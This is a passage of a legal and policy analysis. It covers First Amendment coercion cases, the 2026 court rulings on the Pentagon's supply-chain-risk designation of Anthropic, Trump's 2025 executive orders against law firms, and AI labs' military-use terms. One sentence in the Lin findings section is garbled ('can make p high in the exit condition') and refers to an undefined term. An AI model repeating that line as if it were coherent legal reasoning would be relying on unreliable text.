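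*Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015) involved an official with even less formal power over the firms he threatened. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to shut down the adult section of Backpage, a classified-ads website that he blamed for sex trafficking. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and MasterCard, demanding that they stop processing payments for Backpage's ads and hinting that they could be legally liable themselves. Within days both stopped doing business with the site. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Dart could criticize Backpage but could not threaten the card companies, even though he had no direct authority over them.

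The official in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) was Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, the regulator that licenses insurers and supervises banks. Her department was investigating insurance that the NRA, a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Some of the policies illegally covered intentional crimes. According to the NRA's complaint, after a school shooting in Florida in February 2018, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In April she urged all the insurers and banks she regulated to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, the same concept Operation Choke Point had relied on. Lockton, the broker that ran the main program, had told the NRA in February that it was leaving for fear of losing its New York license. Lockton later agreed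 with the department to stay out of even lawful NRA-endorsed programs.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may try to persuade a private party, but they may not coerce it into punishing speech on their behalf. Conduct is coercive if, in context, it "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording, tone and authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences, with no single factor being decisive.

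The NRA still got no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court to which the case had returned, granted her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The court held that by 2018 no precedent had clearly established this for pressure on firms, such as insurers, whose own business isn't speech.

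A target must also connect its loss to the threat. A month after *Vullo*, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, partly because the platforms often had their own reasons for removing them. Anthropic would face the same problem with many of its customers. It could cite the financial technology company that explicitly tied its smaller contract to the Pentagon dispute, but it would have no useful evidence from a customer that shortened its contract without explanation.

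The Hegseth Directive easily meets the coercion part of the *Vullo* test. It was worded as an order, it came from the head of the department that chooses military contractors, and Lockheed Martin responded by promising to follow it. The purpose is harder to prove, because a government may stop buying from a vendor that rejects its terms. Anthropic therefore had to show that the Pentagon was punishing it for its speech and not only for refusing to sign.

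### Judge Lin's findings on speech

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found on August 27 that it was. She decided the speech claim as ordinary retaliation, which doesn't require proof that the government coerced anyone else. She cited *Vullo* only to reject the idea that pressure on business relationships has nothing to do with speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

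Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael wrote in a memo that the risk grew when the company engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. But Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and during that time the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

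The government also weakened its case by arguing that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that the Pentagon would have punished Anthropic even if the company had accepted its terms on February 27. If so, the threat gave Anthropic no reason to yield. But she also thought the Pentagon might have quietly made a deal after punishing Anthropic in public. Michael's March 4 message suggests the same, so the government lawyers' later position may not describe what the Pentagon would have done.

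Courts usually give the government more freedom as an employer or customer than as a regulator. Under the *Pickering* test, from a 1968 case about a schoolteacher, they weigh the speech against the agency's practical needs. Lin held that this test did not apply because the contractor ban was a "secondary boycott" that reached far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. The ban also made a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defense contractors. She added that the government would have lost under *Pickering* too, since it had no evidence that such broad measures were necessary for national security.

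### Why a post could be unlawful

Lin could strike down the contractor ban only if it counted as final agency action, meaning that it completed the agency's decision-making and had legal consequences. Counsel had conceded in March that the ban had no legal effect. Lin still treated the post as final, citing an earlier case in which the D.C. Circuit reviewed a rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release. She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an order unreviewable, officials could escape review precisely when they exceeded their powers.

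She identified the legal consequence as the implicit threat that the Pentagon would quietly stop contracting with firms that disobeyed. The court accepted that an official's discretion alone can make p high in the exit condition. It also accepted law firms' warnings to contractors as evidence of the ban's effect.

On due process, Lin relied on the stigma-plus doctrine, under which damage to a reputation counts if the government also takes away a legal right. Anthropic could point to a written order that took away its right to compete for federal work, so it did not have to count its lost customers. The payday lenders in the Choke Point lawsuit had a harder task because no agency had formally barred them from anything, and they had to show that losing their banks had effectively shut them out. A company that receives the same threat by telephone would also have to prove its case from the effects.

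The government had given Anthropic no chance to reply before it acted. Lin thought a reply would have mattered. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

Lin also struck down the section 3252 designation. That statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which she read as covering covert acts but not open disagreement about a contract. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on one claim she ruled for agencies such as NASA that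 had taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic lost its other case, over the section 4713 designation, 29 days later by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed the kind of risk the statute covers.

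Katsas began with the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons. He wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had then left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

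Lin's finding that Anthropic had no remote access to Claude does not refute the majority's point, because a model that has learned to refuse a request can do so without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But there was little evidence that this would happen in combat. One refusal problem in the record arose at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a Pentagon software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

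The majority's reading of Section 4713 could cover nearly every major AI developer. The statute addresses the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use, and the majority required no hostile motive. On that reading, a lab that openly trains a model to refuse requests for nerve gas may already meet the definition, and nearly every major developer does something similar. The main remaining limits are that the Secretary must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

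The judges who upheld the designation gave the Secretary wide latitude on those findings. According to the D.C. Circuit case summary, they considered it his responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May 19 argument both judges doubted whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision. Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Lin also accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but said that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any concrete reason to suspect sabotage.

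The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It also considered that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision, though that chance came only after the exclusion took effect. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it received the full determination on March 19, more than two weeks after Hegseth signed it.

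Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over what counts as a supply-chain risk. At the May argument, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach. Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) that she told Anthropic's lawyer she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness," despite Michael's attempts to describe it.

### The case for treating a vendor's limits as a risk

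The government can worry about commanders depending on a vendor's terms even if Anthropic isn't hostile. Michael swore that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its red lines only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to request them. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in a statement carried by Fox News that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems. Thayer grants that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier it depends on.

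This is a good reason not to buy Claude for such systems. The unpredictability that Katsas and Rao mentioned is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The contract does distinguish Anthropic, because Anthropic could later claim that a lawful strike breached its terms, which a lab that accepts all lawful uses can't do.

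But the Pentagon can deal with that risk by choosing another vendor, which Lin expressly allowed and Anthropic had offered to help with. The government answered that ending its own purchases would not stop Anthropic from reaching military systems as a subcontractor. Section 4713 does address subcontracting, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules also restrict subcontractors and that nobody had explained why those rules were inadequate. The government's argument also covers only work for the Pentagon, so it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor's civilian chatbot.

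### Where the two rulings conflict

Both courts had Hegseth's post before them but reviewed different parts of what followed from it. Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit challenged the post only as part of the section 4713 designation, which covers only work for the Pentagon. The court therefore did not uphold Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, and the government had not asked it to.

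| Issue | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 | Direct conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor ban on all dealings | Unlawful | Not upheld | No |
| Presidential Directive | Blocked agencies from carrying it out | Not under review | No |
| Meaning of supply-chain risk | Section 3252 requires an adversary and covert acts | Section 4713 covers any person and requires no bad motive | No, the statutes differ |
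| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Yes |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough | Largely, though the statutes set different procedures |

The two courts' views on motive are the hardest to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on March 3, and both rested on Michael's account of the risk. He would have had to act for different reasons on the same day for one to be retaliation and the other an ordinary purchasing decision. More plausibly, officials had both motives and the courts gave them different weight.

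In practice, the Washington ruling governs a contractor's Pentagon work, and the California ruling governs its civilian work. A contractor that dropped its chatbot after September 25 because it believed "the court upheld the ban" misread the decision.

### A contained risk or a crippling one

The courts also described the harm to Anthropic very differently. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. However, it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In August, the Northern District of California found that the government's actions threatened to cripple the company.

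Much of this difference arose because the appeals court, after Lin's injunction, was considering little more than the loss of Pentagon work, while Lin considered all the measures together, as they would operate if she lifted the injunction. Anthropic's later growth supports the April description, because the company's sales grew rapidly while the section 4713 designation stayed in force. The government cited this growth to Lin, but she gave it little weight because it came after she had blocked the other measures.

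The April description covers only Anthropic, but a designation can frighten other vendors even if its target can withstand it. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

### The pending appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. It also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels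 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not by itself suspend the designation.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, on April 2 but did not seek an emergency stay. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the decision in Washington, and the appeal was still on hold when Lin ruled in August. The Washington decision came in September, so the Ninth Circuit may be the next court to consider whether the Pentagon retaliated. Any appeal from the August judgment would also go there.

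### What a court can undo

Lin moved quickly by the standards of litigation. Anthropic sued ten days after the posts and won its preliminary injunction on the 27th day, though the final ruling took six months. But Lockheed had already announced its decision on the fourth day. In 2015, Visa and MasterCard stopped serving Backpage within days, but the site waited five months for the Seventh Circuit's injunction.

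An injunction against an official does not require the companies he pressured to resume business with his target. The Seventh Circuit ordered Sheriff Dart to send its decision to Visa and MasterCard so that they would at least learn that his threat was unlawful. Apparently, neither company resumed business with Backpage. The case is an imperfect test of whether an injunction can undo the effects of such pressure, because Backpage remained under investigation for its role in prostitution until federal authorities seized it in 2018, and the card companies had good reasons of their own to stay away.

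Damages are even harder to obtain. The federal statute under which Lin reviewed the agencies' actions does not provide them, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation. Anthropic could seek compensation if the government broke a contract with it, but not for sales lost because a private customer decided to buy less. Officials who threaten a company's customers therefore risk being ordered to stop, but seldom have to pay damages. If such a threat made a bank cancel $10 million of business with Anthropic, the company could win every constitutional claim and still recover none of that money.

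Courts can do more about customers who have not yet decided to leave. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reports that after the March injunction, the administration told Lin it had removed the labels from Anthropic and taken other steps so that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude. A contractor that was only making an inventory at that point could stop there. This may have prevented much larger losses than those Anthropic had already suffered, since most of the damage it forecast depended on customers who were still deciding.

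The contractors have less protection than Anthropic. The retaliation test protects speech, and a company that keeps using Claude because it writes good code isn't expressing an opinion. If the Pentagon then passes that company over for a contract, the company probably can't use Anthropic's First Amendment argument and would have to prove that officials broke procurement law.

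## Law firms named in executive orders in 2025

In the spring of 2025, President Trump tried to punish several large American law firms, partly by threatening their clients' government contracts. Thirteen firms under similar pressure either made deals with him, some within days, or sued. Their responses show how the targets of a threat react, whereas the cases of banks and exporters under sanctions mainly show how counterparties react.

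### How the orders reached clients

On March 6 Trump signed an order against Perkins Coie, a firm with about 1,200 lawyers that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. He told agencies to suspend its employees' security clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and officials, and stop hiring them without a waiver. These measures made the firm less useful to anyone with business before the government.

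The section on contracting gave clients reason to fear for their own federal contracts. According to Judge Beryl Howell (2025) in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, agencies had to make contractors disclose any business with Perkins Coie, including work unrelated to a government contract. They then had to review the contracts of everyone who disclosed such business and try to end any contract for which the contractor had hired the firm. A White House fact sheet said more bluntly that the government would "prohibit funding contractors that use Perkins Coie LLP". The firm's fifteen largest clients all held federal contracts or subcontracts and together brought in almost a quarter of its revenue.

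No law stopped an aircraft maker from hiring Perkins Coie for a patent case, so a client that dropped the firm to protect its federal contracts was over-complying. This was only partly anticipatory, because agencies already had a formal instruction to act. The order also gave officials a way to find out who used the firm. The Hegseth Directive did not, so the Pentagon had to add questionnaires later.

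Trump signed similar orders against Paul Weiss on March 14, Jenner & Block on March 25, WilmerHale on March 27 and Susman Godfrey on April 9. The US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that he chose Jenner because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it had once employed. Covington & Burling, which had advised a prosecutor who investigated Trump, received a narrower memorandum in February and neither sued nor settled.

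### Clients who left within days

Perkins Coie lost clients almost immediately after the order. Within hours, a client of seven years pulled back. The next day, a major contractor that had been a client for 35 years gave two pending matters to other lawyers, another client withdrew all its work, and a coalition of four withdrew its joint work. A client that had paid more than $1 million in fees hired a different firm after officials refused to let Perkins Coie's lawyers attend a meeting. Two others, with 15 and 30 open matters, were reconsidering whether to stay.

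This evidence comes from a partner's sworn declaration. The government disputed the firm's claim that the lost revenue was "significant", but Howell found the objection unconvincing. Still, only eight clients had moved work, and a firm of that size has many more.

Fear of losing a contract probably doesn't explain all eight departures. A company whose lawyers can't attend its meeting with an agency has an ordinary reason to hire another firm. The coalition left because its members had to deal with agencies such as the Justice Department. Like the financial technology company that halved its Claude contract, these clients may have doubted whether their supplier could still do the work. The contractor of 35 years fits the exit condition better, but Howell does not give its reason for leaving.

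There is less public evidence on Paul Weiss. A former executive awaiting trial for bribery dropped the firm within days of the order and cited it in a court filing. The firm's chairman, Brad Karp, had already settled when he wrote in a March 23 email to colleagues that the order could easily have destroyed the firm.

### The settlements

Paul Weiss reached its deal on March 20, six days after the order. The firm promised $40 million of free legal work over Trump's term for causes both sides supported, such as helping veterans, and agreed to an outside review of its employment practices. Trump revoked the order the next day.

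Karp told his colleagues that the firm had prepared a lawsuit. He decided against filing it because even a victory would have left clients believing that the firm was "persona non grata" with the administration. He also complained that rival firms were soliciting the firm's clients and recruiting its lawyers. Karp thought a deal would prevent most of the expected loss, and an injunction would prevent little of it.

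The deal cost the firm little money. It called for $40 million of lawyers' time over four years, or $10 million a year, which is about 0.4 percent of the firm's 2024 revenue of roughly $2.6 billion. Any difficulty in the choice came mostly from what it meant for the firm's independence and reputation.

Eight more firms settled over the next three weeks, before any order named them. Skadden, Willkie and Milbank each promised $100 million of free work between March 28 and April 2. On April 11, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman promised $125 million each, and Cadwalader promised $100 million. Including Paul Weiss's share, the total was $940 million. Each of the eight promised more than twice as much as Paul Weiss had, although Kirkland and Latham are also much larger than Paul Weiss.

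These eight firms gave up something the law let them keep because of an order that did not yet exist. But most firms that drew official attention did not make a public deal. On March 17 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent letters to twenty large firms asking about their diversity programs. Six of them later settled without an order, and two, Perkins Coie and WilmerHale, sued over the orders against them. The other twelve did neither, though a letter is a milder threat than an executive order.

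### The lawsuits

The four firms that sued obtained temporary relief very quickly.

| Firm | Order | Lawsuit | First court relief | Final ruling at trial level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | March 6 | March 11 | March 12 | May 2 |
| Jenner & Block | March 25 | March 28 | March 28 | May 23 |
| WilmerHale | March 27 | March 28 | March 28 | May 27 |
| Susman Godfrey | April 9 | April 11 | April 15 | June 27 |

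All four firms won permanent injunctions against the orders. In Jenner's case, Judge John Bates found that the order made the firm "change its speech or suffer a serious injury to its livelihood", according to JURIST's *US federal court permanently blocks executive order targeting law firm* (2025). Judge Loren AliKhan ruled for the last of the four in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). By then, every court that had considered a challenge to one of the orders had blocked it in full.

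The first injunction only partly reassured Perkins Coie's clients. Howell had ordered the government to tell all contractors who had been asked about the firm that they no longer had to answer. At first only the seven agencies named in the lawsuit withdrew their requests, so on March 19 she clarified that all agencies had to. The next day the attorney general and the budget director sent agencies a memo in which they called her ruling wrong, repeated the phrase "dishonest and dangerous" about the firm and reserved the right to act against it. Many clients kept asking for updates so they could decide whether to stay. The firm could not recover the fees it had already lost, because the government is immune from such claims for damages.

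The Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit on March 2, 2026 that it would drop the appeals, then reversed that decision, and the court let it continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. Three judges heard the four cases together on May 14. One was Neomi Rao, who later joined the ruling against Anthropic.

At the hearing, the government's lawyer argued that courts cannot review the president's decisions on security clearances, even if he denied them to all Catholics or all Jews (Curriden 2026, *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*). A former government lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* considered the clearance issue one of the Justice Department's best chances. But winning on that point alone would not restore the threat to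 clients' government contracts. At Perkins Coie, only about 24 of 2,500 employees held clearances, but all of the firm's largest clients were government contractors.

Bloomberg Government expected a decision within weeks of the hearing. A related case, over the lawyer Mark Zaid's security clearance, was argued the same day. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, lists that case as awaiting decision.

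### Clients and partners afterwards

Settling had drawbacks too. In May 2025 four prominent litigators, including Karen Dunn and Jeannie Rhee, left Paul Weiss to start their own firm, though they did not publicly blame the deal. That spring Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher, which had settled, with Jenner, which had fought, in a Delaware lawsuit, without giving a reason. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June that at least eleven large companies were moving work away from firms that had settled, or planned to give more to firms that had fought. Eleven is a small number for firms with thousands of clients, but some clients did penalize firms for settling.

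The journalist David Lat nevertheless thought that the firms that settled had not done badly, according to *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026), a commentary that is very critical of the deals. Perkins Coie also remained in business and announced in November 2025 that it planned to merge with Ashurst, an international firm. A firm may merge because it is strong or because it wants safety, so the plan doesn't show whether fighting helped the firm. Total revenue wouldn't show this either, for the same reasons as with Anthropic.

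The deals did not end the government's pressure on the firms. Howell had noted in May 2025 that, judging by their published terms, the deals seemed only to postpone the threat of an order. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine settling firms and the four that had sued, seeking their communications with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals. The American Bar Association was seeking the same records from the administration in a lawsuit over the attacks on law firms. Some settling firms feared a new order if they resisted the subpoenas, according to *New York Times* reporting quoted by Masnick. This is the problem with assurances that Schelling described, although a subpoena for records is far less serious than another demand for free work.

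The pressure also seems to have affected which firms take cases against the administration. Masnick cites Lat's finding that the largest firms are mostly absent from challenges to Trump's policies. According to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*, small firms that fear retribution less have taken on an outsize share of this work. Large firms may have other reasons to stay away, such as corporate clients who dislike controversy. But if fear is part of the reason, the orders deterred other firms even though the targeted firms kept winning in court.

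### Why some fought and others settled

Dependence on government contractors does not explain well why some firms sued and others did not, since three of the firms that sued relied heavily on such clients. Perkins Coie earned almost a quarter of its revenue from fifteen clients with federal contracts. Jenner said in its complaint that contractors, subcontractors and their affiliates provided more than 40 percent of its revenue. At least 21 of WilmerHale's 25 largest clients were government contractors.

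The type of work a firm does may matter more. Paul Weiss, Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher and Skadden earn much of their money from mergers and private equity. Clients in those areas may need a regulator's approval for a deal even if they sell nothing to the government, and they can't wait months for a judge to rule. Susman Godfrey does litigation almost exclusively. A litigation firm can gain business by fighting its own case, so refusing costs it less.

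Law firms are also unusually vulnerable to departures because partners can take their clients to a rival. If a few important partners leave, others may follow for fear that the firm will become too weak to pay them, much as in Granovetter's cascade. Karp's complaint about recruiters suggests he feared this. But partners can also leave because their firm settled. Suing might therefore drive away more partners than settling at a firm dominated by deal lawyers, but fewer at a firm of litigators.

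Most firms settled after seeing how quickly courts granted relief, so the speed of relief can't explain the settlements. Judge Howell had blocked most of the Perkins Coie order two days before Trump signed the order against Paul Weiss. By April 11, when five firms settled, three of the firms under orders had obtained temporary relief. Quick relief probably helped the firms that sued keep clients who were still deciding whether to stay.

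Differences in leaders' values surely played some part, but they are hard to measure separately from the decision to sue or settle. Calling Perkins Coie's leaders braver because they sued doesn't explain why they sued. Earlier conduct is a better test, but it doesn't clearly separate the firms that sued from those that settled, since Paul Weiss, which settled, also had a long record of taking politically contentious cases without pay.

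The firms that sued and the firms that settled differ more clearly in timing. Of the five firms under a full order, four sued and one settled, while eight others settled before they received one. This fits the earlier prediction that pressure works best before counterparties start to leave. A firm that only expects an order would also find it harder to persuade a judge that it has anything to challenge.

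However, the comparison exaggerates the difference. It leaves out any firm that privately rejected a deal and never received an order, and the twelve firms that received letters but are in neither group may include some of these. Trump may also have named the firms he disliked most, and they perhaps had less hope of a tolerable deal.

Thirteen firms are too small a sample to distinguish between these explanations. Paul Weiss was the only firm to settle after receiving a full order, so anything that set it apart from the other four that received one, such as its private equity clients or Karp's temperament, would fit the facts equally well.

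## Whether AI labs changed their red lines

Eight law firms made deals with the president before any order named them. Other AI labs could have reacted similarly to Anthropic's punishment by giving up limits on military use before the Pentagon threatened them. Checking this requires comparing the dates when labs changed their terms with the dates of the threats. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported on February 15 that officials were pressing four leading labs to accept "all lawful purposes" and might end the relationship with Anthropic. Hegseth's ultimatum followed on February 24 and the two posts on February 27. A lab that loosened its limits before mid-February was probably not reacting to any of these events.

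### Anthropic's terms before and after the ultimatum

Anthropic gave up most of its limits before anyone threatened it with a designation. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said on a podcast that the contract he inherited contained "25 pages of restrictions" and barred the military from using AI to manage a battlefield or defend itself against missiles. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, by the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026), includes a transcript of the interview. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon platforms allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the August ruling of the Northern District of California. In the talks that began in the fall of 2025, Anthropic gave up everything except its two red lines, though at that stage it is known to have risked only the loss of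 a customer.

Michael's account of those talks is disputed. He says that when he asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile that would leave two minutes to respond, Anthropic told him to call. An Anthropic spokesman called a similar accusation "patently false" in Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, and said every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defense. Both sides could be right about the contract terms, since Michael was describing the old contract and Anthropic its proposals for a new one, but their accounts of the telephone call conflict.

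In January, Michael wrote that Anthropic's limits were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei answered that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not rule it out.

The court's account does not show Anthropic offering to drop either limit after February 24. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The Next Web reports that the day before the designation, Amodei objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". The designation could refer to Hegseth's post or the formal letter, but the objection came after the ultimatum in either case.

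The Pentagon made the concessions that became public in that final week. Its offer included some of Anthropic's proposed wording on surveillance and autonomy, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Anthropic feared that the department could still set those limits aside when it thought this necessary. On the morning of February 27, Hegseth's team was ready to delete phrases such as "as appropriate" that would have let it reinterpret its promises later, according to reporting in *The Atlantic* summarized by The Decoder. By the afternoon, the talks were stuck on bulk data about Americans. Michael wanted permission to collect and process commercial data, which the government can buy without a warrant.

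Both sides kept drafting after the posts. In his March 4 email, Michael thanked Amodei for sending the last draft quickly and said they were "very close" and that he was "running out of time". This email is hard to reconcile with his statement on the podcast that Anthropic had pulled out on the Thursday before the deadline. The court describes the exchange of drafts but does not quote them, so it is unclear whether the gap narrowed because Anthropic softened its wording, the Pentagon did, or both did. The Pentagon had reason to compromise because it was using Claude in a war and could not replace it quickly.

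Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on March 5 that Amodei was negotiating again, but no agreement followed. In late April, Anthropic was the only major lab without a Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Anthropic was still contesting its designation in November, after the September ruling that Reuters reported. It has not publicly given up either red line. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, but the court's account does not include the terms of that use.

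Months later, the government's lawyers argued that the Pentagon feared sabotage regardless of what was in the contract. This undermined the logic of the ultimatum because, if true, accepting the terms on February 27 would not have prevented any of the loss from the designation.

This argument can't explain Anthropic's refusal, because the lawyers made it long after the deadline. Hegseth had made the designation conditional on a refusal, and Anthropic had to judge his offer as it stood then. The lawyers were also defending the designation as a security measure, which gave them a reason to say the risk did not depend on the contract dispute. Still, the next lab to receive such an ultimatum can read their brief and wonder whether accepting the terms would end the matter.

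### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI dropped that general ban two years before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. In July 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the military, as did Anthropic, Google and xAI. In February 2026 it was still undecided whether OpenAI's models would run on classified networks, and on what terms.

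On February 23, a source told Axios that the Pentagon had approached OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency" but that the two sides were "not close" to a deal (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026)). OpenAI announced a deal four days later, hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

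OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three red lines: no use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The contract language OpenAI published is weaker. It lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Its ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information also refers to existing law.

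OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change. The published text supports this claim best for weapons, because it cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous systems by its January 2023 date. The surveillance clause names statutes and an executive order but does not explicitly exclude later amendments.

Besides relying on the contract, the company runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own safety software and has employees with security clearances working with the military. The cloud restriction keeps the model out of weapons that must operate without a connection, such as some drones. It would not stop people or other software from using the model's answers to choose targets.

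On March 2, after widespread criticism, OpenAI published an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including "deliberate" tracking of Americans with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services. The revised agreement was reportedly still unsigned the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

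The amendment addressed the same kind of data that had blocked Anthropic's deal on Friday, so OpenAI seems to have won on Monday at least part of what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. Critics doubt it won much. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official pointed to the word "intentional" as an escape clause. For example, an agency that buys phone-location records to follow foreigners could say it collected Americans' records only incidentally. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers from purchased data as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his objection follows from the published wording.

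Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to CNBC reporting cited by The Intercept. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, told a critic that she was not obliged to share the contract's language. Outsiders therefore have to judge OpenAI's red lines from the excerpts it chose to publish and from heavily redacted documents released later.

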